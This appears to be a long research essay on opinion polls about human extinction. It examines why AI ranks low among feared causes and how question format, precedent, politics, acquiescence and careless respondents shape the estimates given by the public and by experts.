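Much of the difference comes from how the polls count answers. A poll that asks about each hazard separately counts everyone who worries about it, while a poll that asks people to choose counts only those who put it among their top few. Suppose a hundred people all think nuclear war is the most likely way for humanity to end, followed closely by a pandemic, climate change and AI. If a pollster asks about each hazard separately, all four could score 100 percent. If the pollster asks the same people for their top three, AI scores zero.

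Something like this seems to happen in the real surveys. Adding up the concern column of YouGov's 2023 poll shows that the average respondent was at least somewhat concerned about 4.2 of the nine causes. Since 17 percent were concerned about none, the others averaged about five. A person with five concerns and three choices has to leave two out, and a cause that ranks fifth will often be one of them. In practice people leave out even more, since YouGov's respondents in August 2025 picked only about two causes each.

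A question that limits people to three choices can undercount those who believe in a given threat. In the 2025 Rapture survey, 46 percent of Americans said the end of the world foretold in Revelation will happen, but only 14 percent picked a religious apocalypse as a likely cause of human extinction. Some may not count the apocalypse as extinction if the saved live on in heaven, and others may expect nuclear war to bring it about. But some of the gap probably comes from people who believe in the apocalypse and used their three choices on other causes.

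Pandemics, like AI, fall further behind nuclear war when people have to choose between causes. Their share is about 80 percent of the nuclear figure when people rate each cause, about half when they choose up to three, and about a fifth when they choose one. AI's 4 percent in the single-choice survey therefore reflects the dominance of nuclear war more than any special scorn for AI. AI's share also drops relative to that of pandemics, but much less than it does relative to that of nuclear war. It is about four-fifths of the pandemic share or a little more when people rate each cause, and between 46 and 62 percent of it when they have to choose.

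In YouGov's British poll *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see* (2023), 17 percent of respondents picked AI as one of their top three likely causes of extinction, and 38 percent picked climate change. When asked about each threat separately, 64 percent wanted the government to make contingency plans for AI and 82 percent wanted them for climate change. This suggests that many people who leave AI out of their top three still take it seriously, though wanting a plan does not mean they expect extinction.

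Having to recall threats, rather than choose them from a list, seems to have put AI at a further disadvantage in Britain. When YouGov gave people a list, 17 percent chose AI, more than half as many as the 29 percent who chose pandemics. When people had to think of the causes themselves a year later, 9 percent named AI, about a quarter as many as the 37 percent who named pandemics. Both questions allowed up to three answers, so that limit can't explain the difference. The likelier reasons are the two that Rethink Priorities proposed, that AI didn't come to mind or that people were embarrassed to write it down.

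Americans may now need less prompting to name AI as an extinction risk. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes four surveys, each of 300 Americans, who listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. AI appeared in 7 percent of the lists in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. The group counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". With samples this small, the rise from 12 to 15 percent could be chance, but the rise from 15 to 24 percent is unlikely to be. The latest figure is higher than either of the 2025 results YouGov got by showing people a list, even though seeing AI on a list reminds people that it is an option.

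That comparison is less striking than it looks. The Observatory recruited its respondents from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they may well know more about AI than the average American. They also had to give three answers, while YouGov's respondents could choose to give only one. The post calls the method rough and acknowledges that some participants did not take every question seriously.

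Readers of the post objected that someone might think AI is quite likely to end humanity and still list three other causes first. The author replied that extinction seems so unlikely to most people, "almost absurd", that very few would have three other serious worries. The surveys above don't support this. About 90 percent of Rethink Priorities' British respondents gave exactly three answers, and YouGov's American respondents were concerned about four causes on average. Some of those answers were probably given just to fill a box, but leaving out AI is still only weak evidence that a person dismisses it.

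### Does precedent explain the order?

The ranking of causes by public concern almost perfectly fits the prediction that people discount unprecedented catastrophes. The top four are nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and people know from Hiroshima, the two world wars, COVID-19 and a warming planet how each might begin. The other five causes have no such precedent, and AI ranks highest among them.

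The fit is worse on likelihood, where an act of God comes third, ahead of both pandemics and climate change. A divine destruction of humanity has no historical precedent, but it is familiar to believers, and many Americans grow up hearing that one is coming. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), social psychologists in the United States found that about a third of the people they surveyed expect the world to end in their lifetimes. If the absurdity heuristic works by comparing an idea with what a person already knows, a story that many people believe, such as Revelation, may do as well as a precedent. There are stories about AI too, but people know that *The Terminator* is fiction.

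Asteroids pose a different problem for the explanation from precedent. An impact probably finished off the dinosaurs, but no asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. Americans nonetheless rated asteroids more likely than AI to end humanity, and more of them picked asteroids from the 2025 lists. The lack of a deadline in YouGov's question can't fully explain this. A large impact is reasonable to expect over hundreds of millions of years, but Rethink Priorities' British survey asked only about the next hundred years, and a quarter of respondents still named a cosmic event. Perhaps people count the dinosaurs as a precedent. If so, precedent includes what people learned at school as well as disasters they remember, which makes it a much looser idea.

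COVID-19 offers a better test, because it was a large new precedent for one hazard on the list. It should have made extinction by pandemic seem more likely, but in Britain it hardly did. In 2016, 27 percent of Britons picked a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*. The figure was 30 percent in YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022), after almost two years of the disease, and 29 percent in 2023. A precedent for the start of a catastrophe is usually also a precedent for getting through it, so people may have learned from COVID-19 both that a pandemic can shut down the world and that humanity survives it, and these lessons may have cancelled each other out.

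Differences between groups of respondents give some support to a milder version of the theory, in which unfamiliarity lowers concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70 and 69 percent, so the gap between concern about nuclear weapons and concern about AI was 7 points among frequent users and 32 points among people who never used AI. This is what we would expect if the idea of extinction by AI seems less absurd to people who have seen what AI can do.

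Age could also produce this result, however. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over, and younger people are also more likely to use AI tools. Many more Americans used AI by April 2026 than three years earlier, but the share concerned about extinction was almost the same, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity itself causes concern.

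Younger adults were far more concerned than older ones about extinction in general (62 percent to 29), and about AI, climate change, asteroids, aliens, acts of God and infertility. The two groups did not differ in their concern about nuclear weapons or world war. Americans over 65 in 2023 grew up during the Cold War, so they may have kept a fear they learned early while discounting hazards that came to public attention later. This explanation fits asteroids and acts of God less well, since neither is a new idea.

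Precedent is a fair explanation of why some form of war ranks first. It explains much less about the order of the other causes, and it can't explain why AI ranks below asteroids when people choose among causes.

### News, politics and actual danger

News coverage can move these rankings quickly. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that the share had jumped to 61 percent, while the figures for other causes had hardly changed. The invasion gave people a new reason to think about nuclear war but set no new precedent, since nobody had used a nuclear weapon. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely*, 46 percent of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. People who already expect such a war need only believe that nobody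 would survive it to expect extinction.

Heavy coverage alone is not enough. COVID-19 did not push pandemics up the British list, and AI, despite all its coverage, reached only 16 percent in August 2025. The deciding factor may be whether the coverage presents the subject as a threat to everyone's life. Most coverage of AI has been about other things, and the public's associations reflect that. In a separate YouGov survey of Britons in 2023, 17 percent thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52 percent thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs.

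A 2026 survey by the research firm Public First supports this. Just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, note that this put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between the great powers. The survey was not about extinction, and no poll published in 2026 seems to have repeated YouGov's comparison of causes. But it shows that AI can rank high when people have to choose among their general worries. People probably think about AI often but don't connect it with the end of humanity, which would explain why it ranks low among causes of extinction.

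Political allegiance explains much of the gap between AI and climate change. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change and 12 percent picked AI. Among Republicans, 12 percent picked climate change, 18 percent picked AI and 19 percent picked pandemics. Nationally, AI trailed climate change by 18 points. The poll included only 286 Republicans, so AI's lead over climate change among them might be chance, but AI was clearly not far behind. Nuclear war was the only one of the five leading hazards on which the parties agreed, with 56 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans picking it.

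Republicans may choose AI more often than Democrats do without being more worried about it. People who reject climate change as a cause of extinction can choose another risk instead, and some will choose AI. Elsey and Moss found the same tendency in their 2023 American survey, where AI was the top choice of 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often, and Elsey and Moss suggested this explanation because the same voters seldom named climate change. They recommended checking it by asking people to rate each risk separately. YouGov's concern question does roughly this for the United States, and in 2023 conservatives and liberals were about equally concerned about AI, which supports the explanation. The gap between AI and climate change in a choice question therefore depends partly on how many respondents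 accept climate science, which has nothing to do with how absurd they find AI.

The simplest explanation for the order would be that people have judged the dangers correctly. Their judgment can be compared with that of a *Lancet* commission of dozens of experts, which assessed 17 global threats to health in October 2026. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission gave only two of them "extinction potential" before 2100, and considered both improbable. These were nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create biological weapons. The commission placed climate change and naturally occurring pandemics in a lower tier, as threats that could cause enormous loss of health without ending humanity. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century.

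By that assessment, the public is right to put nuclear war first, but wrong to put AI below climate change and pandemics, and even more wrong to put it below asteroids. A well-informed person might have had good reasons to rank AI low, but most respondents can't have been following the commission's reasons, since its ranking is close to the reverse of theirs for everything except nuclear war. The commission is only one group of experts, and it reported after the extinction surveys, so it can't settle how dangerous AI is.

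The categories don't match exactly either. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus and the virus killed everyone, the commission would count the deaths under malicious AI. A respondent who imagined the same events would reasonably tick "a pandemic". A few people who seem to rank AI below disease may have been thinking of something like this.

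## What probability do people give, and how much does the question's format matter?

Asking people for the probability of extinction by AI is the most direct test of whether they dismiss it outright, since those who do should answer at or near zero. A number also seems clearer than an answer like "somewhat likely", but the number people give depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. In one project, the same group of Americans gave a median answer of 2 percent on one occasion and 1 in 30 million on another.

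### Three summaries of one survey

On 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The group recruited people through Prolific and adjusted the answers of 2,407 of them to match the adult population on age, education, party and other traits. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent.

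These numbers can all describe the same answers because the distribution is heavily skewed, with many people near zero and the rest spread over much higher figures. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 87 percent, the most common answer would be 1 percent, the median 15 percent (halfway between 10 and 20) and the mean 26 percent. Without the three highest answers, the mean would drop to 9 percent.

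Americans most often put the risk at 1 percent, but half put it at 15 percent or more, and the mean estimate is about 25 percent. A headline that gave only the 1 percent figure would suggest that the public had nearly dismissed the idea, while one that gave only the mean would suggest that the public was frightened. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution.

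These figures don't show how many people dismiss the risk outright. Rethink Priorities separately estimated that 13 percent of adults would answer exactly zero, close to the 10 percent who chose "impossible" in YouGov's poll two months earlier. People who answered 1 percent are harder to classify. Some may have meant one in a hundred, which is an alarming chance of everyone dying, while others may have picked the smallest whole number above zero to avoid sounding too certain. Even if all of them were dismissing the risk, they and those who answered zero would not be a majority, because about half of adults would answer 15 percent or more.

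Americans had rated extinction by AI much less likely in April 2023, when Rethink Priorities offered answers in words. About 66 percent called it "not at all likely" within ten years. Only 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty, according to its *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). The longer deadline in June explains some of the difference.

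People may also use words like "not at all likely" for chances well above zero. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low figure. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15 percent. That was the median answer in Rethink Priorities' survey, so some of the people who gave it may also have considered themselves optimists.

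### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

Karger's institute, an American research group, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. To compare the participants with ordinary people, it put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. The graduates' median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

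The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

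The estimate for AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for all causes fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. On the second occasion, the typical graduate rated AI as a third as likely to kill everyone by 2100 as a random baby was to become president.

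The estimate for AI was two-fifths of the estimate for all causes when people gave percentages and half of it when they completed "1 in X". Both estimates were lower in the second format, which suggests that people's comparisons between risks are more stable than the probabilities they give for each one. The graduates also gave nuclear war a median of 2 percent, the same as AI, although far fewer people chose AI than nuclear war in polls that asked them to choose among causes. Rounding may partly explain the equal medians, since people who think in whole percentages have few small numbers to choose from.

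Even the percentages vary widely between surveys. For extinction by AI before 2100, Rethink Priorities found a median of 15 percent and the institute found 2 percent. Both recruited through Prolific, but Rethink Priorities adjusted its sample to represent all adults, while the institute surveyed only graduates. Rethink Priorities also asked its respondents about the CAIS statement, which may have raised their estimates. It surveyed them months after the release of ChatGPT, while the institute's tournament ended before that release.

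### Was it the format or the examples?

The researchers changed the answer format and introduced the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The graduates were also answering for a second time. Someone shown a list of rare events and then asked to reconsider may well conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

One theory is that asking for percentages inflates the estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued that people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and see "1 in X" mainly for things like lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely would then write 1 percent in one format and 1 in a million in the other, and mean the same by both.

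Research on how people read such numbers gives this theory a little support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "1 in 20" chance as riskier than a "5 percent" chance, although the two are equal. If the same is true when people choose the numbers themselves, they would need to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to make a danger sound equally remote. But this probably explains only a small part of a 600,000-fold drop. The graduates could also give very small percentages. When the institute asked for the percentage chance of extinction by AI before 2030, their median answer was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000.

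Another reader thought the rare examples were the more likely cause and proposed a test. Researchers could show one group the rare events as percentages, and another group more common events in "1 in X" form, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). No one seems to have published this experiment for extinction.

Karger told 80,000 Hours that his team at the institute later removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and that several people then chose the lowest probability still on it. These people seem to have taken their number from the examples. Karger was unsure whether they were very bad at judging small probabilities or were just trying to say that the risk is very low.

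Showing people low probabilities can also reduce their estimates when the answer format stays the same. Earlier research had found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed those experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. A small subset cannot explain the graduates' answers, because a median of 1 in 30 million means that about half of them answered that low or lower. The earlier experiments also showed people low probabilities for the outcome they were judging, whereas lightning strikes have nothing to do with AI.

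### Are the smaller numbers more accurate?

Karger believes that most people have little feeling for rare events and often cannot tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000. Everyday events are seldom that rare, so people get little practice judging such probabilities. If he is right, a list of known probabilities should help by giving them something to compare against.

He demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and the lightning example brought her very close to the right answer.

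This was one person answering one question, and Karger did not claim that the approach always works. Deaths from stings also appear in official statistics, and Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew something about both. Knowing how often lightning kills people does not help as much with AI, which has never caused an extinction and works completely differently. The graduates' second answers may therefore be worse than their first. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle which were better, because survival is very likely whether the risk is 2 percent or 1 in 30 million.

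### Fifty percent and the bottom of the scale

High answers can mislead too. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea", and someone who does this in a survey will type 50 without believing that humanity has an even chance of dying out. A respondent who had never thought about the question would then appear to be among the most alarmed. In the example of the ten people, leaving out the one who answered 50 lowers the median from 15 to 10 and the mean from 26 to 23.

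Offering people ranges makes such answers even harder to interpret, because a range around the middle suits both people who believe the odds are even and people who have no idea. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending an event at Harvard University chose from ranges of probability. Before the event, their median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment by AI was the 40 to 60 percent range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in their own numbers had a median of 5 percent. People who chose to attend such an event were probably more worried than most, and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, but the paper also lists the ranges as a possible reason for the gap.

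Sliders can pull answers in the other direction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) used a slider that ran from 0 to 100 percent and started at zero. A person who left it there would have been recorded as ruling out the risk, whatever they thought. Others may have stopped too soon, as people often do when they adjust an estimate from a starting point. Starting the slider at 50 would probably have pushed answers up and made uninformed respondents look worried.

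The slider also moved in steps of 1 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 had to choose between zero, which means impossible, and 1 percent, which is a hundred times too high. A scale like this can't distinguish people who find AI extinction absurd from people who have considered it and think it very unlikely.

### Do experts give lower numbers?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, laypeople did not give extinction by AI much lower probabilities than people who study it. We would expect much lower probabilities if laypeople dismissed the possibility because it is strange to them. The tournament included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. For extinction by AI before 2100, the graduates' 2 percent was between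 the AI experts' median of 3 percent and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. For extinction from any cause, the graduates' 5 percent was between the experts' 6 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent.

Over the tournament's months of debate, the AI experts' median estimate fell from 6 to 3 percent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. Karger was not sure that the discussion caused even these changes. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can anticipate about unprecedented events.

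The experts were not a random sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long campaigned on extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. Their absence probably raised the superforecasters' median a little.

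Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose their experts differently, and found that voters were more worried than the experts. In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts who had recently published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Both groups judged 18 possible harms from AI "in the next decade or two". Three of these were existential risks, namely an AI dictatorship, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Both groups thought these risks much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but voters rated them more likely than the experts did. If their statistical model used the standard scale for its type, the voters' odds were roughly double the experts'.

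Everyone used the same slider, so its starting point should matter less for comparing voters with experts than for the size of the estimates. The experts' low response rate is a more serious problem. The researchers emailed 8,000 conference authors and 120 replied (1.5 percent), and those who replied may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. The voters also gave higher answers than the experts for AI risks in general, so their higher estimates for existential risks may partly reflect a broader distrust of AI.

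The largest set of expert answers comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The researchers' answers were therefore skewed in much the same way as the public's. Their median was also lower than the 15 percent that Rethink Priorities found among the public, even though their question covered more outcomes and had no deadline. (Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models, whose median was 10 percent, but thinks they were probably echoing what people have written, including published polls of experts.)

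More recent figures are just as far apart. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, was 5 percent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 points. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures have no data behind them and that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. Also in September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited a panel of experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The panel's estimates were far lower than the Anthropic researcher's,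 even though they could include catastrophes well short of extinction.

| Who answered | Outcome | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities, June 2023) | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Percentage | Most common answer about 1%, median 15%, mean 26% |
| 912 US graduates (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
| The same group, asked again | Extinction by AI before 2100 | "1 in X", after ten examples | Median 1 in 30 million |
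| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Percentage | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Percentage | Median 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (in Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 (in *The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction by AI before 2100 | Percentage | Mean about 3% |
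| Expert panel (in Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | AI-related catastrophe | Percentage | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |

When the experts and the public both answer in percentages, the public does not look especially dismissive. No one had tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview, so their estimates might fall sharply too. One of his colleagues, replying to readers of the tournament announcement, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts' answers about the future of AI also change substantially when researchers frame the question differently.

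### Which answers look like dismissal?

The answers given as percentages are evidence against outright dismissal. Only 13 percent of American adults would answer zero, and even the graduates' median of 2 percent is far too high for an event that people consider absurd. But the "1 in X" answers fit the prediction well, since one in 30 million is almost zero.

Both formats influence the answers. In percentages, a person who thinks extinction is "almost impossible" has to type a string of decimal places or settle for 0 or 1. In the "1 in X" format nobody can answer "impossible", because every value of X leaves some chance, and the examples encourage very low probabilities. Many of the graduates probably had no number in mind on either occasion. They just felt that extinction by AI was very unlikely and gave a low figure on whatever scale they had. That would be a milder judgement than the absurdity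 heuristic predicts, because they had not ruled the idea out.

The median could also have fallen without the more worried graduates changing their answers. When the graduates gave percentages, half of them answered 2 percent or less. If that half had all moved to 1 in 30 million or lower and everyone else had kept their first answer, the median would have fallen just as far. If a tenth of the group had said 20 percent the first time and 1 in 5 the second, the mean would still be at least 2 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who give a low percentage may be close to dismissing the risk, but it does not show that high percentages depend as much on the question's format. The institute could check this by comparing each person's two answers.

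## Can the answers be taken as beliefs?

Someone who ticks "somewhat concerned" in an online survey may never have thought about AI and extinction before seeing the question. Survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a non-attitude, and they worried about such answers long before there were polls on AI. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the research, starts from studies of voting in the 1950s, which found that ordinary voters had a limited and distorted grasp of political ideas. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

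Commenters in an online forum made the same objection to YouGov's first poll in April 2023. One warned that people will always answer questions about things they know nothing about, but that such answers are easy to sway and don't affect how anyone votes or acts. Another thought the public had no opinion on the subject yet, so the results would depend entirely on the framing.

The poll's numbers give this objection some support. YouGov (2023) offered five answers, two of which counted as "concerned". If respondents had chosen at random, about 40 percent would have counted as concerned, not far below the reported 46 percent. Random answers from large samples would also give similar totals in each poll, so stable results don't prove that respondents believe what they answered.

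But the answers were not purely random, because they varied with the hazard and the respondent's age. Random answers would give 40 percent for every hazard, whereas YouGov's second poll that month found 66 percent concerned about nuclear weapons and 25 percent about an alien invasion. Adults under 30 were also twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI. The answers may reflect belief in the danger, but they may also reflect the wording of the question or a habit of saying yes.

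### Likely, or just terrible?

David Moss, a co-author of Rethink Priorities' surveys, pointed out that the phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous. Respondents may be taking into account how likely extinction is, or may only mean that it would be terrible if it happened. People also tend to answer the question they think the pollster has in mind, and some may tick "very concerned" to show that they oppose human extinction. Moss expected this to raise the figures slightly.

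The share of respondents concerned about each of the nine causes of extinction on YouGov's list ranged from 25 to 66 percent, most likely because some causes seemed more probable than others. If respondents had only been saying how bad extinction would be, they should have been about equally concerned about all nine, since the outcome is the same. For AI, almost as many people called extinction likely as were concerned about it.

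In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked about likelihood and impact separately. Participants thought existential risks from AI were much less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, but rated their impacts about the same. That is strange if they were picturing everyone dying. The ten-point scale may partly explain the result, because it leaves little room to rate anything above a serious harm. Some participants may also have been expressing general unease about AI without thinking through what each item would mean.

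### People who agree with anything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Researchers can measure it by reversing the question. They show half the sample the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". If people responded only to the content, both versions would give the same estimate of how many people believe he endorsed Trump.

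Political scientists compared opposite wordings of 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and facts in the United States and China. For all but one, more people seemed to believe the claim when agreeing meant endorsing it than when agreeing meant rejecting it. For example, 64 percent seemed to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails when the statement was worded that way, but only 22 percent did when it was worded the opposite way.

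If acquiescence shifts the results of the two versions equally far in opposite directions, the true figure is halfway between them, and each is off by half the gap. In the FBI example the error is 21 points, but most are much smaller. When another team repeated part of this work in August 2025, the average gap was about 12 points on a low-quality online platform and 5 on a better panel, so the errors were about 6 and 2.5 points.

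The AI poll most exposed to this problem is the AI Policy Institute's, in which 76 percent of voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Subtracting 6 points would leave 70 percent, and subtracting an error as large as the one in the FBI example would leave 55 percent, still a majority.

No one seems to have run the direct test of asking half of a sample whether they agree that AI could never threaten the human race. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a series of American surveys that included some reversed questions, such as whether people support or oppose regulation that slows AI down. The researchers did not vary the framing systematically because that would have made the survey too long.

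The Yahoo poll described by Android Central came close to such a test by accident, because it asked people to judge rival forecasts. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 percent said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity and also likely that it would never surpass human intelligence. Some of these respondents were probably calling everything likely, though an AI less intelligent than people could still destroy them, for instance by setting off a nuclear war.

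### Careless and joking respondents

Other respondents barely read the questions. *More than just noise* defines careless responding as failing to read or properly process a survey's questions, so that the answers do not reflect what the person thinks. It is a particular problem for opt-in polls, whose respondents sign up online and usually earn a reward for each survey. YouGov and Prolific both use opt-in panels, and several researchers who study AI extinction risk find their participants through Prolific.

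Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested how common bogus respondents are. In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social network that Pew had invented. Eighteen percent failed at least one of the four questions. Seven percent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, but this fell to 1 percent after Pew removed those who had failed.

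Careless respondents can produce a false finding. In an online survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 4 percent of Americans said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with added checks. Every report of swallowing household cleaners came from respondents who were inattentive, careless or inclined to say yes to anything. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong.

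False answers distort a poll most when the true figure is close to zero, as it is for drinking bleach, and less when nearly half the sample gives the answer. Suppose that 18 percent of YouGov's respondents in April 2023 were bogus, as in Pew's sample, and that all of them claimed to be concerned about AI. The concerned share among genuine respondents would then be 28 out of 82, or 34 percent. If the bogus respondents had split evenly, it would be 45 percent.

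Excluding the bogus respondents would hardly change the share who dismissed the risk. Even if none of them chose "impossible", that share would rise only from 10 to 12 percent. Careless clicking could also have made the 10 percent figure too high, since a few stray answers can matter when a share is so small.

Differences between age groups are less reliable. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, possibly to avoid being screened out and losing the reward. In a 2022 experiment by Pew Research Center, 12 percent of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In a later Pew study, 15 percent of under-30s in opt-in samples answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, most of them about uncommon things. If 15 percent of YouGov's under-30s had said yes to everything and the rest had answered as people over 65 did, 41 percent of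 under-30s would have said they were concerned about AI, compared with 30 percent of people over 65. That difference is about a third of the gap YouGov found.

False answers could also explain the link between concern and knowledge. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, according to Nanji, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Non-attitudes should be most common among people who know least, so this gap would be evidence of real belief if respondents described their knowledge truthfully. But people who falsely claim to have been to the space station might also falsely claim to know a great deal about AI.

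Opt-in panels also miss people who are seldom online, who may worry less. But in April 2023, 37 percent of people who never used AI tools were concerned, so even a public made up entirely of such people would not collectively be dismissing the risk. Polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally free of bogus respondents, according to Mercer. Quinnipiac normally samples at random, and its September 2026 poll found 73 percent concerned, the highest level in any of these polls.

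### Earlier questions and named causes

Concern stayed at 46 percent in YouGov's second April 2023 poll, which dropped the alarming lead-in questions and offered "impossible" as an answer. That poll had a sampling error of about 3 points, so all the changes together probably shifted the result by no more than three or four points, though individual changes may have had larger effects that partly cancelled out.

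A question about pausing AI development gives some idea of how much wording might affect answers. In the first poll, 69 percent supported a six-month pause after reading about technology leaders' fears. In the second, YouGov gave each person one of three wordings at random. Support was 57 percent when the question contained no arguments, 61 percent with the original wording, and 60 percent when it also gave the critics' reply. Support was thus about 4 points higher when the question mentioned only the fears than when it gave no arguments, but with only about 330 people per version, that difference could be chance.

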